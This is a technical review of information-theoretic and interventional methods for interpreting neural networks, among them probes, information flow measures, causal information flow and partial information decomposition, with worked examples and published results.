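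In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose that a probe should have exactly the same form as the component that receives the activations. They applied this to attention heads, which score each pair of words by multiplying their vectors by two matrices, called the key and query matrices, and comparing the results. Their probe had the same form but newly trained matrices, and they used its attention weights to predict a sentence's syntax tree, which records which word depends on which.

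They estimated that an English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree. The probe extracted 28.0 of these bits, or 90%, from the best layer of BERT. It extracted 27.7 and 25.5 bits from the related models ALBERT and RoBERTa, and far less from an untrained network. The researchers also tried a more restricted probe with identical key and query matrices, inspired by earlier work on syntax. It recovered only about 23 bits, so a probe weaker than a real attention head can miss roughly 5 bits that the head could extract.

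This measurement is better motivated than one with an arbitrary probe. However, the probe has the form of an attention head but not its weights, so the result is an upper limit on what one head could extract. None of BERT's own heads produced attention weights that closely resembled syntax trees, although several heads might extract the syntax jointly. Testing whether a network uses the information it could extract requires interventions.

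It is also unclear how much of the network the probe should copy, because an activation in the residual stream is available to every later layer. A probe that copied all of those layers would be powerful enough to bring back much of the original problem, while one that copied a single head would miss information that several layers could extract together.

No restricted probe can rule out a computation altogether. *Representation biases* (2025) gives the example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces an encrypted version of the ordinary program's result. A network that worked this way could follow the same steps as Network 1, and a simple probe would find nothing at any of them. Such calculations are too slow for many practical uses, which is some reason to expect trained networks to use simpler formats.

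### Comparing two networks directly

A researcher can also compare the layers of two networks with each other, which avoids having to choose a variable such as A AND B. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, distinguish two ways in which layers Z₁ and Z₂ can be equivalent. They are functionally similar for a task Y if neither has information about Y that the other lacks. They are representationally similar if neither has information about the input X that the other lacks:

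I(X;Z₂ | Z₁) = I(X;Z₁ | Z₂) = 0.

For the XOR networks, both of these quantities are 0.5 bits, because each hidden layer distinguishes two inputs that the other does not. Network 1's distinguishes 00 from 11, and Network 2's distinguishes 01 from 10. So a researcher can use an information measure to detect that the networks differ without a hypothesis about how. This reply is stronger than the one about A AND B, although the measure doesn't show what either network computes.

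However, the two hidden layers are functionally similar for Y because both determine it. They also pass a test called stitching, in which researchers connect one network's early layers to another's later layers through a simple map. If the map sends OR − AND to one input of Network 2's output neuron and 0 to the other, the combined network computes XOR correctly, and a similar map works in the opposite direction. Successful stitching therefore doesn't show that two networks use the same method.

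Almudévar and Ortega found the same pattern in 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image-recognition models. Layers that could reconstruct each other accurately almost always supported the same task, but many that supported the same task could not reconstruct each other. The results also depended on the class of maps allowed, so two layers could look different under rotations alone and nearly identical under general linear maps. They think researchers should choose the class to suit their purpose. They did not test transformers.

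Networks that use the same algorithm can store their intermediate results differently, so a difference between two layers may still be incidental. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) address this by comparing groups of networks. They wrote six algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates. They built each algorithm into a transformer and produced 100 variants of that transformer, all with at least 96% accuracy.

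The score compares how similar a network's activations are, up to a linear map, to those of its own variants and to those of another algorithm's variants. It is near 1 if the network's own variants are no more similar to it than the other algorithm's are, and near 0 if they are consistently more similar. Pairs of different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, and pairs of a sorting and a duplicate-finding algorithm scored 0.01. Recorded activations can thus show that networks with nearly identical outputs use different methods, and roughly how different those methods are.

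The comparison relies partly on intervention, though. Sun and Toneva produced variants of an existing language model by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on a task, and they used earlier researchers' circuits to identify those components.

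## Information a network carries and information it uses

Two networks' activations can differ in ways that never affect their outputs. To find out which activations affect the output, a researcher has to know what the rest of the network does with them. A neuron can carry a lot of information that later layers don't use, and a neuron that carries no information about a variable can still control whether that variable affects the output.

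### An ignored neuron and a gate

Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, give an example of a network that carries information it does not use. One hidden neuron's activation closely follows some property of the input, such as a person's sex, but all of the neuron's outgoing weights are zero. Removing the neuron therefore does not change the network's output, however much information the neuron carries.

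In the other network, one neuron acts as a gate. To put numbers on their example, suppose the gating neuron carries G and another neuron carries a message M, where G and M are independent fair bits. The output neuron is a ReLU that receives M − 2G.

| M | G | Output | Output without G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

G is independent of M, so it carries 0 bits about M. Removing G still raises the output's information about M from 0.31 bits to 1 bit. G does carry 0.31 bits about the output, but a researcher who looked only for information about M would miss this.

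Similar gates occur in models of real nervous systems. In *Information flow through a model of the C. elegans klinotaxis circuit*, Izquierdo, Williams and Beer (2015) simulated the neurons a small worm uses to steer towards salt. The neurons that bend the worm's neck also receive a rhythmic signal, which doesn't depend on the salt but regulates how much information about the salt those neurons carry at each moment.

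### M-information flow

Venkatesh and his co-authors wanted to measure how information about a chosen message M moves through a network. Their earlier paper, *Information Flow in Computational Systems* (Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover, 2020), sets a requirement for such a measure. If no part of the system carries information about M at one moment, no part should carry any later.

Ordinary mutual information fails this requirement because of synergy. Suppose one neuron in a layer holds Z, a fair bit independent of the message M, and another holds M XOR Z. Only the two together carry information about M, so if each neuron were measured separately, the message would seem to vanish and then reappear in the next layer.

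The natural fix is to measure how much information a neuron adds when another neuron's activation is already known. Someone who knows Z learns M from M XOR Z, so the conditional mutual information I(M; M XOR Z | Z) is 1 bit. But the result depends on which other neurons are known. If the layer has two copies of each neuron, each neuron adds nothing once all the others are known, so every neuron scores zero again.

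The definition therefore looks for the most favourable set of other neurons. Venkatesh and his co-authors define the M-information flow of a neuron V as

F_M(V) = max over V′ of I(M; X(V) | X(V′)),

where X(V) is the neuron's activation and V′ is any set of other neurons in the same layer, including the empty set. All four neurons in the example now score 1 bit. The two that carry Z score as high as the others, although Z has nothing to do with M, because the next layer can't recover M without Z. The calculation quickly becomes expensive, since a neuron in a layer of 20 has 524,288 possible sets V′.

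M-information flow still gives the wrong answer for the ignored neuron and the gate. The ignored neuron has a large flow because the definition doesn't include its outgoing weights. The gate's flow is zero because G adds no information about M, whether or not M is already known. More generally, inferring the effects of interventions from observations requires further assumptions. Venkatesh and colleagues therefore tested whether the measure is useful in practice.

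### Pruning networks trained on biased data

They trained small networks on data in which an attribute such as sex was related to the inputs or the correct answers. They then measured two information flows, one about the correct answer and one about the attribute. To choose between a neuron's outgoing connections, they multiplied the neuron's flow by the size of each connection's weight. Finally, they removed one connection at a time and measured the change in the network's accuracy and bias, where bias means how well someone could guess the attribute from the output.

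Researchers estimated the information in the activations by training classifiers on them. For example, if a classifier guesses a balanced yes-or-no attribute correctly 90% of the time, the activations must carry at least 0.53 bits of information about it.

They used three sources of data and trained 100 networks for each design:

- Synthetic data had three input features, two of which depended strongly on the attribute. The networks had one hidden layer of three neurons.
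- Census data consisted of 10,600 records from the United States in 1994, selected so that two thirds of the men and one third of the women had high incomes. The networks predicted income, and had one or two hidden layers of three neurons.
- MNIST images showed four of the handwritten digits. The networks separated 4s and 9s from 5s and 8s, the attribute was whether the digit was odd or even, and there were five hidden layers of six neurons.

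The table gives the correlation between a connection's weighted flow and the change in accuracy or bias after the connection is removed. Most of the correlations are negative because removing connections with larger flows tended to reduce accuracy or bias more.

| Network | Connections | Accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | From the inputs | −0.35 | −0.47 |
| Synthetic | To the outputs | −0.20 | −0.03 |
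| Census, one hidden layer | From the inputs | −0.77 | −0.52 |
| Census, one hidden layer | To the outputs | −0.11 | −0.18 |
| Census, two hidden layers | From the inputs | −0.57 | −0.62 |
| Census, two hidden layers | Between hidden layers | −0.51 | −0.48 |
| Census, two hidden layers | To the outputs | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| MNIST | From each hidden layer | −0.19 to 0.03 | −0.09 to 0.12 |

The strongest correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because they concern connections from the inputs, where the information is a property of the data rather than of the network's computation. Weighted flow also includes the size of the weight, and removing a large weight would tend to have a large effect whatever information the connection carries. The best evidence about hidden neurons comes from connections between the hidden layers of the larger census networks, where weighted flow accounts for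 about a quarter of the variation. In the MNIST networks it accounts for less than 4%, which Venkatesh and colleagues attribute to the small effect of any single connection in a network of that size.

A second experiment depends less on the weights. The researchers gradually weakened the neurons or connections with the highest ratio of bias flow to accuracy flow. On the synthetic data, this reduced bias by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy by about 2 points. On the census data, it gave a better trade-off between bias and accuracy than weakening randomly chosen neurons, although the ratio for a whole neuron doesn't include its weights. The method also worked on MNIST, where the correlations for single connections were weak.

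These results show that cases like the ignored neuron and the gate were too rare in these networks to make the measure useless. Training may make ignored neurons less likely. Gradient descent adjusts a neuron's incoming weights based on the neuron's effect on the output, so a neuron with no outgoing weights is never trained to track anything. But the measure could still mislead for another neuron or a different type of network, so high flow can help researchers choose which neurons to test first, but they still need to run the tests.

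Such a prediction is still valuable in neuroscience, the field for which the researchers developed the measure. Neuroscientists can record from many places in a brain but can intervene in only a few, and some interventions can't be undone. In an artificial network, anyone with access to the weights can remove a neuron and put it back, so there is much less reason to rely on a prediction.

### Relay information

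A measure can also take the network's answer into account. Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, define the relay information of a group of hidden neurons as the information that the correct digit, the network's answer and the group all share, given the activations of the remaining neurons. In a network with one hidden layer, this simplifies to

I_R = I(digit; answer | remaining neurons),

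because the hidden layer as a whole determines the answer. In other words, relay information is the part of the link between digit and answer that the remaining neurons can't account for. An ignored neuron scores zero because the other neurons already determine the answer. The gate also scores zero, however, since nothing is left to learn about M once its neuron is among those that remain.

Hintze and Adami tested relay information on MNIST classifiers with 20 hidden neurons, after reducing each activation to one of two values. They trained one network on all ten digits in the usual way. They assembled the other from ten networks with two hidden neurons each, every one trained separately on a different digit, so they knew in advance which neurons mattered for which digit. They then set groups of neurons to zero and measured the effect. In an analysis that also considered the size of the group,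 relay information explained at least 75% of the variation in the effect on the assembled network and at least 45% in the ordinary one.

Even in the assembled network, one neuron that appeared to relay information about the digit 1 was entirely redundant. In the ordinary network, many neurons that relayed information were not essential, because others carried the same information.

### Decodable but not used

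Researchers who probe language models face the same problem. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues proposed a test called amnesic probing. As *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes it, they used a linear probe to find the directions that encode a property such as part of speech, removed those directions from the activations, and measured how much the model's performance changed. They found that a probe's success was a poor guide to how much the property mattered for the task.

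In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran a more detailed test on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model. They told the model to give false answers to true-or-false questions about topics such as cities and inventors, and examined a probe that detects truth in its activations. They split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Their dictionary had 16,384 features.

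They then ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to a small change in them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 on both lists. Removing features from both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

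The size of the gap partly reflects how the researchers chose the features. Sensitivity to a small change is a causal property, so features that ranked high for sensitivity were likely to have larger effects. The gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5% when they chose features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. Even so, the probe's weights alone did not identify the features that mattered most to the model. The shared features did not make the model more honest. Of 90 answers that changed in one test, 86 went from "true" to "false", whatever the correct answer was.

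In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) used a task whose correct method is easier to state. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on nested brackets such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, a model must find the most recent one that is still open. Knowing the depth, or number of open brackets, is not enough, because the depth is 2 after both "([" and "[(", but the next closing bracket must be "]" in the first case and ")" in the second.

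A probe could recover the depth, but on the harder versions of the task, removing the directions it had found did not reduce accuracy. When the researchers instead stopped the second layer from attending to the matching bracket, accuracy on distant pairs fell by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a random connection. They found a similar contrast in transformers that matched a verb to its subject in simple sentences.

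When the researchers intervened on the vectors that determine where the head attends, they found that the directions from the probes helped direct its attention, so the models may still have used the depth. Removing information can have no effect because the network has another copy of it, or because the information remains in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Removal can also have an effect because it damages unrelated information. According to Tiwari and colleagues, Canby and colleagues emphasised in 2025 that an intervention should remove all of the target property and leave unrelated information intact.

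*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which the gap between the information a model carries and the information it uses appeared as avoidable errors. The model had to choose one of about 50 candidate answers. On the questions it got wrong, a probe on its last layer recovered the right answer 74% of the time, 37 times as often as chance. The model's overall accuracy of 25.5% implied that it used at least 0.65 bits about the answer, while the probe's accuracy corresponds to about 3.3 bits. The comparison is rough because the first figure covers all the questions and the second covers only those the model got wrong.

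A network can also use activations from which a probe can barely recover the answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied transformers that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, the vectors for image patches containing objects influenced the answer, although a probe could barely recover the count from them. In the final layers, a probe could read the count accurately from the same positions, but changing those vectors no longer affected the answer, probably because the network had already moved the information elsewhere.

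### When information becomes a representation

These experiments matter for what it means to say that a network represents something. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state of a system to represent a feature:

1. The state carries information about the feature, in the sense of mutual information.
2. The system can exploit that information.
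3. Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, which means behaviour that survives small changes in the circumstances.
4. The state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

Yetman's example is a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the streets, and someone who navigates with it exploits that information. If the person could use the map only to soak up spilled milk, the information about the streets would be unexploitable. The map also carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but nobody uses that information to navigate.

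The neuron with no outgoing weights meets only the first condition. That condition excludes very little in a language model, because the activations almost always identify the prompt exactly. The other three conditions separate representations from information that is merely present. Yetman expects researchers to need interventions to check whether a system can exploit the information a state carries. But he doesn't claim that the conditions are necessary, so a state that fails one of them might still count as a representation on another account.

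Jacqueline Harding proposed a similar account in 2023, but also required that a representation can be wrong. Yetman rejects this requirement because a representation alone doesn't explain success or failure. Someone who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost. The example also shows why a researcher who has found a representation still has to find out what the rest of the system does with it to explain the computation.

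### Measuring causes in bits

Since interventions are needed anyway, a researcher could build them into the information measure itself. The contrast is clearest with transfer entropy, an observational measure that Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000 for systems that change over time. The transfer entropy from B to A is

T(B→A) = Σ p(a′, a, b) log₂ [p(a′ | a, b) / p(a′ | a)],

where a′ is the next state of A, a is its recent history, and b is the current state of B. It measures how much B helps someone predict A who already knows A's past.

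Suppose neurons A and B each copy the other's previous activation, and A starts at 0 and B at 1. Both then alternate between 0 and 1. B completely determines A's next activation, but A's own past already predicts it, so the transfer entropy from B to A is zero.

In 2008, Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani proposed a measure that uses interventions instead. They called it information flow, but "causal information flow" avoids confusion with M-information flow. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, give the formula, which in the notation of causal abstraction is

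I(A→B | do(S)) = Σ p(s) p(a | do(s)) p(b | do(a, s)) log₂ [p(b | do(a, s)) / p̄(b | do(s))].

Here S is a set of other variables that the researcher also sets, and p̄(b | do(s)) is the average of p(b | do(a, s)) over the values of A. The researcher sets S, sets A to each of its values as often as that value would normally occur, and calculates how many bits B then provides about A. For the two alternating neurons, the result is 1 bit.

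Effective information is a related measure in which A is set to each of its possible values equally often. Giulio Tononi and Olaf Sporns introduced it in 2003, and Erik Hoel and colleagues later used it to compare descriptions of a system at different scales.

A chain of two neurons shows how the measures differ. Neuron A copies an input bit that is 1 in 10% of cases, and neuron B copies A. Setting A to either value always gives B the same value. Normally B is 1 with probability 0.1, so the causal information flow from A to B is 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) = 0.47 bits. The table compares this chain with a network in which both neurons copy the input directly.

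| Measure | B copies A | Both copy the input |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information between A and B | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Causal information flow from A to B | 0.47 bits | 0 bits |
| Effective information from A to B | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The recorded activations are identical in the two networks, so no observational measure can distinguish them, but both interventional measures do. These two measures give different strengths for the connection because causal information flow uses the network's normal inputs and effective information uses its full capacity. Both choices have drawbacks. Causal information flow changes when the inputs change, even if the network stays the same. Effective information avoids this, but it can depend on activations that never occur in practice, and the researcher must first choose a range for any neuron whose activation has no upper limit.

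Setting a variable isn't always enough to reveal its effect. If Y is A XOR B and B varies freely, setting A leaves Y equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the flow from A is zero. If the researcher also sets B, the flow from A is 1 bit. Similarly, for the gate, G has no effect on the output when the researcher sets M to 0 and completely determines it when M is set to 1. The flow from G is therefore 0.5 bits on average, although G carries no information about M.

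Lizier and Prokopenko compared transfer entropy with causal information flow in a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule updates each cell from its own state and those of its two neighbours. Under the rule they studied, the left neighbour affects the cell only when the right neighbour is 0. With random cells, the causal information flow from the left neighbour would therefore be 0.5 bits. In the patterns that developed, they measured a flow of 0.523 bits, but the transfer entropy was 0.080 bits when they accounted for the cell's last 16 states.

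In much of the automaton, each cell repeated a short cycle, forming a regular background. Transfer entropy there was close to zero because a cell's own past predicted its future, but changing a neighbour would still have changed the cell. Transfer entropy was high at the gliders, small patterns that travel across the background and interact when they collide. Causal information flow was no higher at the gliders than elsewhere, because every cell follows the same rule.

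Lizier and Prokopenko conclude that researchers should use causal information flow to find which cells affect which, and transfer entropy to study the computation that emerges from them. Their results show that an observational measure can reveal large-scale structure that a causal measure of single cells misses, though they acknowledge that a causal measure of larger patterns might also reveal it. For researchers who can't intervene, they suggest a version of transfer entropy that accounts for the other neighbour but only the cell's most recent state. It gave 0.521 bits, very close to the causal figure, but they warn that it can be badly wrong if an important combination of states never appears in the data.

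Causal information flow is an information-theoretic measure, but it belongs in a mechanistic account because it shows which parts of a network affect which others, and how strongly. It doesn't show what any part computes. If neuron B output the opposite of A instead of copying it, every figure in the table would stay the same. By Woodward's test, the measure shows that changing A would have changed B, but not what B's output would have been.

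Measuring every connection doesn't solve this problem. In both of the XOR networks with equal information, the causal information flow is 0.5 bits from each input to each hidden neuron and 0.81 bits from each hidden neuron to the output, if the researcher sets the other variable in each case. These figures are the same even though the hidden neurons compute OR and AND in one network and neither function in the other. To calculate them, a researcher must first find out how each neuron responds to every combination of its inputs. Those responses already show which function the neuron computes, but a number of bits doesn't.

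Discarding detail can still be useful for comparing systems. Izquierdo and colleagues analysed simulated worm circuits that had the same wiring but very different connection strengths. The pattern of information flow was highly consistent across the circuits, and the researchers suggest that it captures general principles of how the circuit works. The shared wiring and task could account for some of this consistency, but a list of one circuit's connection strengths would not have revealed what the circuits had in common.

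## Redundant and synergistic information among components

Most neurons combine several inputs, and the number of bits that flow along one connection doesn't show how. An AND neuron needs both of its inputs, but when a neuron receives the same signal twice, one of the inputs is redundant. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) introduced partial information decomposition, which separates such cases by splitting mutual information into parts. It is the most direct attempt to use information measures to describe how components work together.

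### Four parts and three equations

Suppose two sources, X₁ and X₂, carry information about a target Y. Some of the information may be redundant, so that either source gives it. Some may be unique to one source. The rest is synergistic, so only the two sources together give it. If R is the redundant part, U₁ and U₂ are the unique parts and S is the synergistic part, then

I(X₁;Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂;Y) = R + U₂

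I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S.

Researchers can calculate the left-hand sides from data, but three equations can't determine four unknowns. Subtracting the first two from the last gives

S − R = I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y).

Ordinary information theory determines the numerical difference between synergy and redundancy, but not the size of either. To calculate them separately, researchers must also define one of them, usually redundancy.

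For XOR, the definition of redundancy makes no difference. Redundancy can't exceed the information in either source, and each input alone gives none, so redundancy must be zero and the whole bit is synergy. For the AND neuron, the definition can matter. With fair bits, each input gives 0.311 bits about the output and together they give 0.811, so S − R is 0.189. Redundancy could be anything from 0 to 0.311 bits, and synergy anything from 0.189 to 0.5.

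Williams and Beer define redundancy by looking at each outcome of the target separately. They calculate how much each source reduces the surprise of that outcome, take the smaller of the two figures, and average over the outcomes:

I_min = Σ p(y) min[I(Y=y;X₁), I(Y=y;X₂)].

An AND neuron outputs 1 a quarter of the time, so this outcome has a surprise of 2 bits. Input A must be 1 when this happens, and knowing this reduces the surprise to 1 bit, so A gives 1 bit about the outcome. The same calculation gives 0.082 bits about the outcome 0. Input B gives identical amounts, so the redundancy is ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 0.082 = 0.311 bits. That leaves no unique information and 0.5 bits of synergy.

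### Copying two bits

Suppose the output is a copy of both inputs, Y = (A, B). Each input gives 1 bit about the output, and together they give 2 bits. One would expect A to provide one bit, B to provide the other, and the two to share no information about the output.

Williams and Beer's measure instead gives 1 bit of redundancy. Each of the four outcomes has a surprise of 2 bits, and knowing either input reduces it to 1, so each input gives 1 bit about every outcome. The equations then give no unique information and 1 bit of synergy. *A Partial Information Decomposition Based on Causal Tensors* (2020) notes that the measure doesn't distinguish the same information from the same amount of information. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) shows that the measure stays constant as the two copied inputs go from identical to independent.

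In *Quantifying unique information*, Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013) start from the unique parts instead. They say a source has unique information if someone who sees only that source can make some decision better than someone who sees only the other. Someone betting on the first copied bit always wins after seeing A but wins only half the time after seeing B, so A has unique information. By the same argument, B does too.

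To measure how much, they consider every joint distribution Q that preserves each source's relation to the target, and take the smallest conditional mutual information:

U₁ = min over Q of I_Q(X₁;Y | X₂).

In the copy example, only one distribution qualifies, because the output determines both inputs. Each input then has 1 bit of unique information, and there is no redundancy or synergy.

| Example | Definition | Redundant | Unique to A | Unique to B | Synergistic |
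|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Williams and Beer | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| AND | Bertschinger and colleagues | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Copy | Williams and Beer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy | Bertschinger and colleagues | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The definitions agree about AND because its inputs have the same relation to the output, so neither input has unique information. Another measure, Blackwell redundancy, also gives 0.311 bits for AND, according to *Partial information decomposition* (2024).

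*Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that no decomposition for three or more sources can at once give the intuitive answer for copied bits, satisfy Williams and Beer's basic requirements for redundancy, and keep every part from being negative. For example, let A and B be independent fair bits, let C be A XOR B, and let the target be a copy of all three. The total is 2 bits, since any two of the bits determine the third. No two of the bits share any information. But each bit is available either from itself or from the other two together, which makes three separate parts of 1 bit each. Since these add up to 3 bits, the remaining parts must sum to −1 bit.

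*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) sets out which desirable properties of a decomposition are compatible. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) conclude that no definition is best for every purpose and that researchers should choose one that suits their data and problem.

This is a serious problem for explaining a network by its synergy. The claim that the two neurons combine their information is true of the copying network under one definition and false under the other. The safest claims rest on S − R, which is the same under every definition. If S − R is positive, there must be some synergy, but if it is zero or negative, whether there is any depends on the definition.

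Even when the two definitions agree, they don't identify the computation. The hidden neurons compute different functions in the two XOR networks with equal information, but for both networks, each definition splits the hidden pair's 1 bit of information about the output into 0.311 redundant bits and 0.689 synergistic bits.

### Storage, transfer and modification

Information measures might still narrow down the possible algorithms, as Michael Wibral, Joseph Lizier and Viola Priesemann argue in *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014). They point out that findings at one of Marr's three levels don't constrain what could be true at another, and they propose to link the levels with information theory. Mutual information between a task's variables and neural activity connects the task to the implementation. Measures of how each part stores, transfers and modifies information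 connect the implementation to the algorithm. Researchers can calculate storage and transfer for each part at each time step, which gives a kind of "footprint" of the algorithm.

Storage is the information that a part's past gives about its next state. Transfer entropy, which measures transfer, equals the sender's unique information plus its synergy with the receiver's past. Modification is harder to define, but a natural candidate is the synergy alone, because it reflects what a part produces by combining its past with its input.

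Three simple neurons show what these measures can distinguish. Each starts in a random state, 0 or 1, and receives a new random bit at every step.

| Next state | Storage | Transfer | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current state | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| The input | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The current state XOR the input | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

No definition of redundancy would change these figures, because one of the two sources always gives zero bits by itself. The figures constrain the algorithm. For example, a neuron that shows 1 bit of synergy isn't just relaying its input.

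But the constraint is loose, since a neuron that output the opposite of the XOR would have the same figures. The storage figure is also easy to misread, because it is zero even though the XOR neuron needs memory to track whether it has received an odd or even number of 1s. It is zero because the neuron's current state doesn't predict the next one without the input.

Inferring mechanisms from statistics raises a deeper problem. A high-order mechanism generates a system's data by acting on three or more parts jointly, while high-order behaviour is a statistical pattern in the data that involves three or more parts. In *Disentangling high-order mechanisms and high-order behaviours in complex systems*, Rosas and colleagues (2022) point out that high-order behaviour doesn't require a high-order mechanism.

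*Synergistic signatures of group mechanisms in higher-order systems* (2024) gives an example from physics. Each of three spins (tiny magnets) can point up or down, and each pair tends to point in opposite directions. All three pairs can't do so at once, so at a low temperature two spins point one way and one points the other. This leaves six equally likely arrangements. One spin gives 0.082 bits about another, but two together give 0.333 bits about the third. Synergy minus redundancy (S − R) is 0.17 bits, so there is synergy under every definition, although the spins interact only in pairs.

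Two neurons in a network can have synergistic information about a third without influencing it. Suppose neuron 1 carries a random bit K, neuron 2 carries K XOR M, and neuron 3 carries M, a random bit independent of K. If the network computes all three directly from its input, neurons 1 and 2 have 1 bit of synergy about neuron 3. Yet neuron 3 receives no input from either, and setting them to other values wouldn't affect it.

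A mechanism can also combine two parts without producing synergy. If an AND neuron receives two inputs that are always equal, it has 1 bit of redundancy and no synergy, even though its weights are unchanged and it still outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1.

*Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) uses "non-diagnostic" for cases in which a simpler model reproduces a high-order pattern without the original mechanism. Rosas and colleagues don't dismiss such patterns, because researchers can use them to answer questions about what a system does as a whole. But non-diagnostic cases limit Wibral and colleagues' proposal. A footprint shows which statistical relations an algorithm has to produce, but researchers need interventions to find out which parts carry out its steps.

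### How many neurons hold a piece of information

Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, use the decomposition to ask how many neurons someone must observe together, on average, to get a piece of information about the right answer. They call the result representational complexity:

C = (1 / I(T;S)) Σ Πₖ mₖ.

Here T is the correct label, S is the set of neurons, Πₖ is the size of the kth part of the information, and mₖ is the smallest number of neurons needed to obtain that part. For two neurons, mₖ is 1 for redundant and unique information and 2 for synergistic information. With Williams and Beer's definition, the two inputs of an AND neuron have a complexity of 1.62.

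The disagreement about copying also affects this measure. If two neurons each hold one independent bit, their complexity is 1.5 under Williams and Beer's definition and 1 under Bertschinger and colleagues'. Ehrlich and colleagues use another definition, based on the possibilities that each observation rules out. They find a complexity of 1.67 for four neurons that each hold one binary digit of a label from 0 to 15, and they attribute this to synergy. On the intuitive view of copying, however, each neuron has its own digit, so the complexity should be 1.

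They trained 20 networks on MNIST and rounded each activation to one of eight values during and after training. The rounding is part of the network, like the noise in Goldfeld and colleagues' experiments. Three successive layers had only five neurons each, because a full decomposition has 7,579 parts for five neurons and over 7.8 million for six. Complexity fell during training and was lower in later layers. A network that classified small colour photographs showed a similar pattern after a short plateau.

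By this measure, single neurons came to hold more of the information about the label. The fall in complexity from one layer to the next is less certain, because it didn't appear under an alternative measure by Reing and colleagues. For wider layers, Ehrlich and colleagues group neurons and treat each group as one source. When the groups are pairs, the true complexity can be anywhere from one to two times the calculated value.

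These results come from recorded activations rather than interventions. They suggest that an observer could read the label from fewer neurons at once, but not that the next layer does so. A researcher could test this by removing individual neurons and checking whether the network loses the information that the decomposition assigns to them.

### A synergistic core of attention heads

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, combined an information decomposition with interventions. They recorded attention heads in several families of language models while the models generated 100-token answers to prompts on grammar, arithmetic, reasoning and other tasks. For every pair of heads, they measured the synergy and redundancy that persisted from one token to the next. They ranked each head by how synergistic its interactions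 were relative to how redundant.

Attention heads in the middle layers tended to be synergistic, while those near the input and output tended to be redundant. The researchers call the middle region a synergistic core and compare it with a similar pattern in the human brain. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, they found the core among the "experts", blocks that the model activates selectively, rather than among attention heads. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually.

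They tested the importance of the core in three ways:

- **Ablation.** They removed heads or experts in order of their ranking, starting with the most synergistic, and measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's predictions before and after. The predictions changed more than when they removed components in random order.
- **Noise.** They added random noise to the weights of the 25% most synergistic components. Accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell more than when they disrupted random components, and it fell least when they disrupted the most redundant ones.
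- **Further training.** They trained only half of the heads in a small mathematical model. With reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, training the most synergistic half gave better results than training a random half or the most redundant half. With supervised training on worked examples, there was no significant difference.

These interventions show that the ranking picks out heads that matter, but not that the heads matter because they combine information. The most synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, while the random sets came from the whole model. Middle layers might be more important for some other reason, so a better comparison would match synergistic heads with less synergistic ones from the same layers.

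Redundancy doesn't fully explain the other half of the result either. If two heads carry the same information, removing one should do little harm, but removing both should lose that information. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues disrupted a quarter of the heads at once and still found that disrupting the redundant ones had the smallest effect. Either enough copies of the shared information remained elsewhere in the model, or that information wasn't necessary.

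A researcher could test whether two particular heads work together by removing each separately and then both at once. Suppose the two heads together add 5 to a word's score.

| How the heads contribute | Loss without head 1 | Loss without head 2 | Loss without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| They add 2 and 3 separately | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Both must be present | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 5 |

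Removing many heads in order of their rank doesn't separate these cases.

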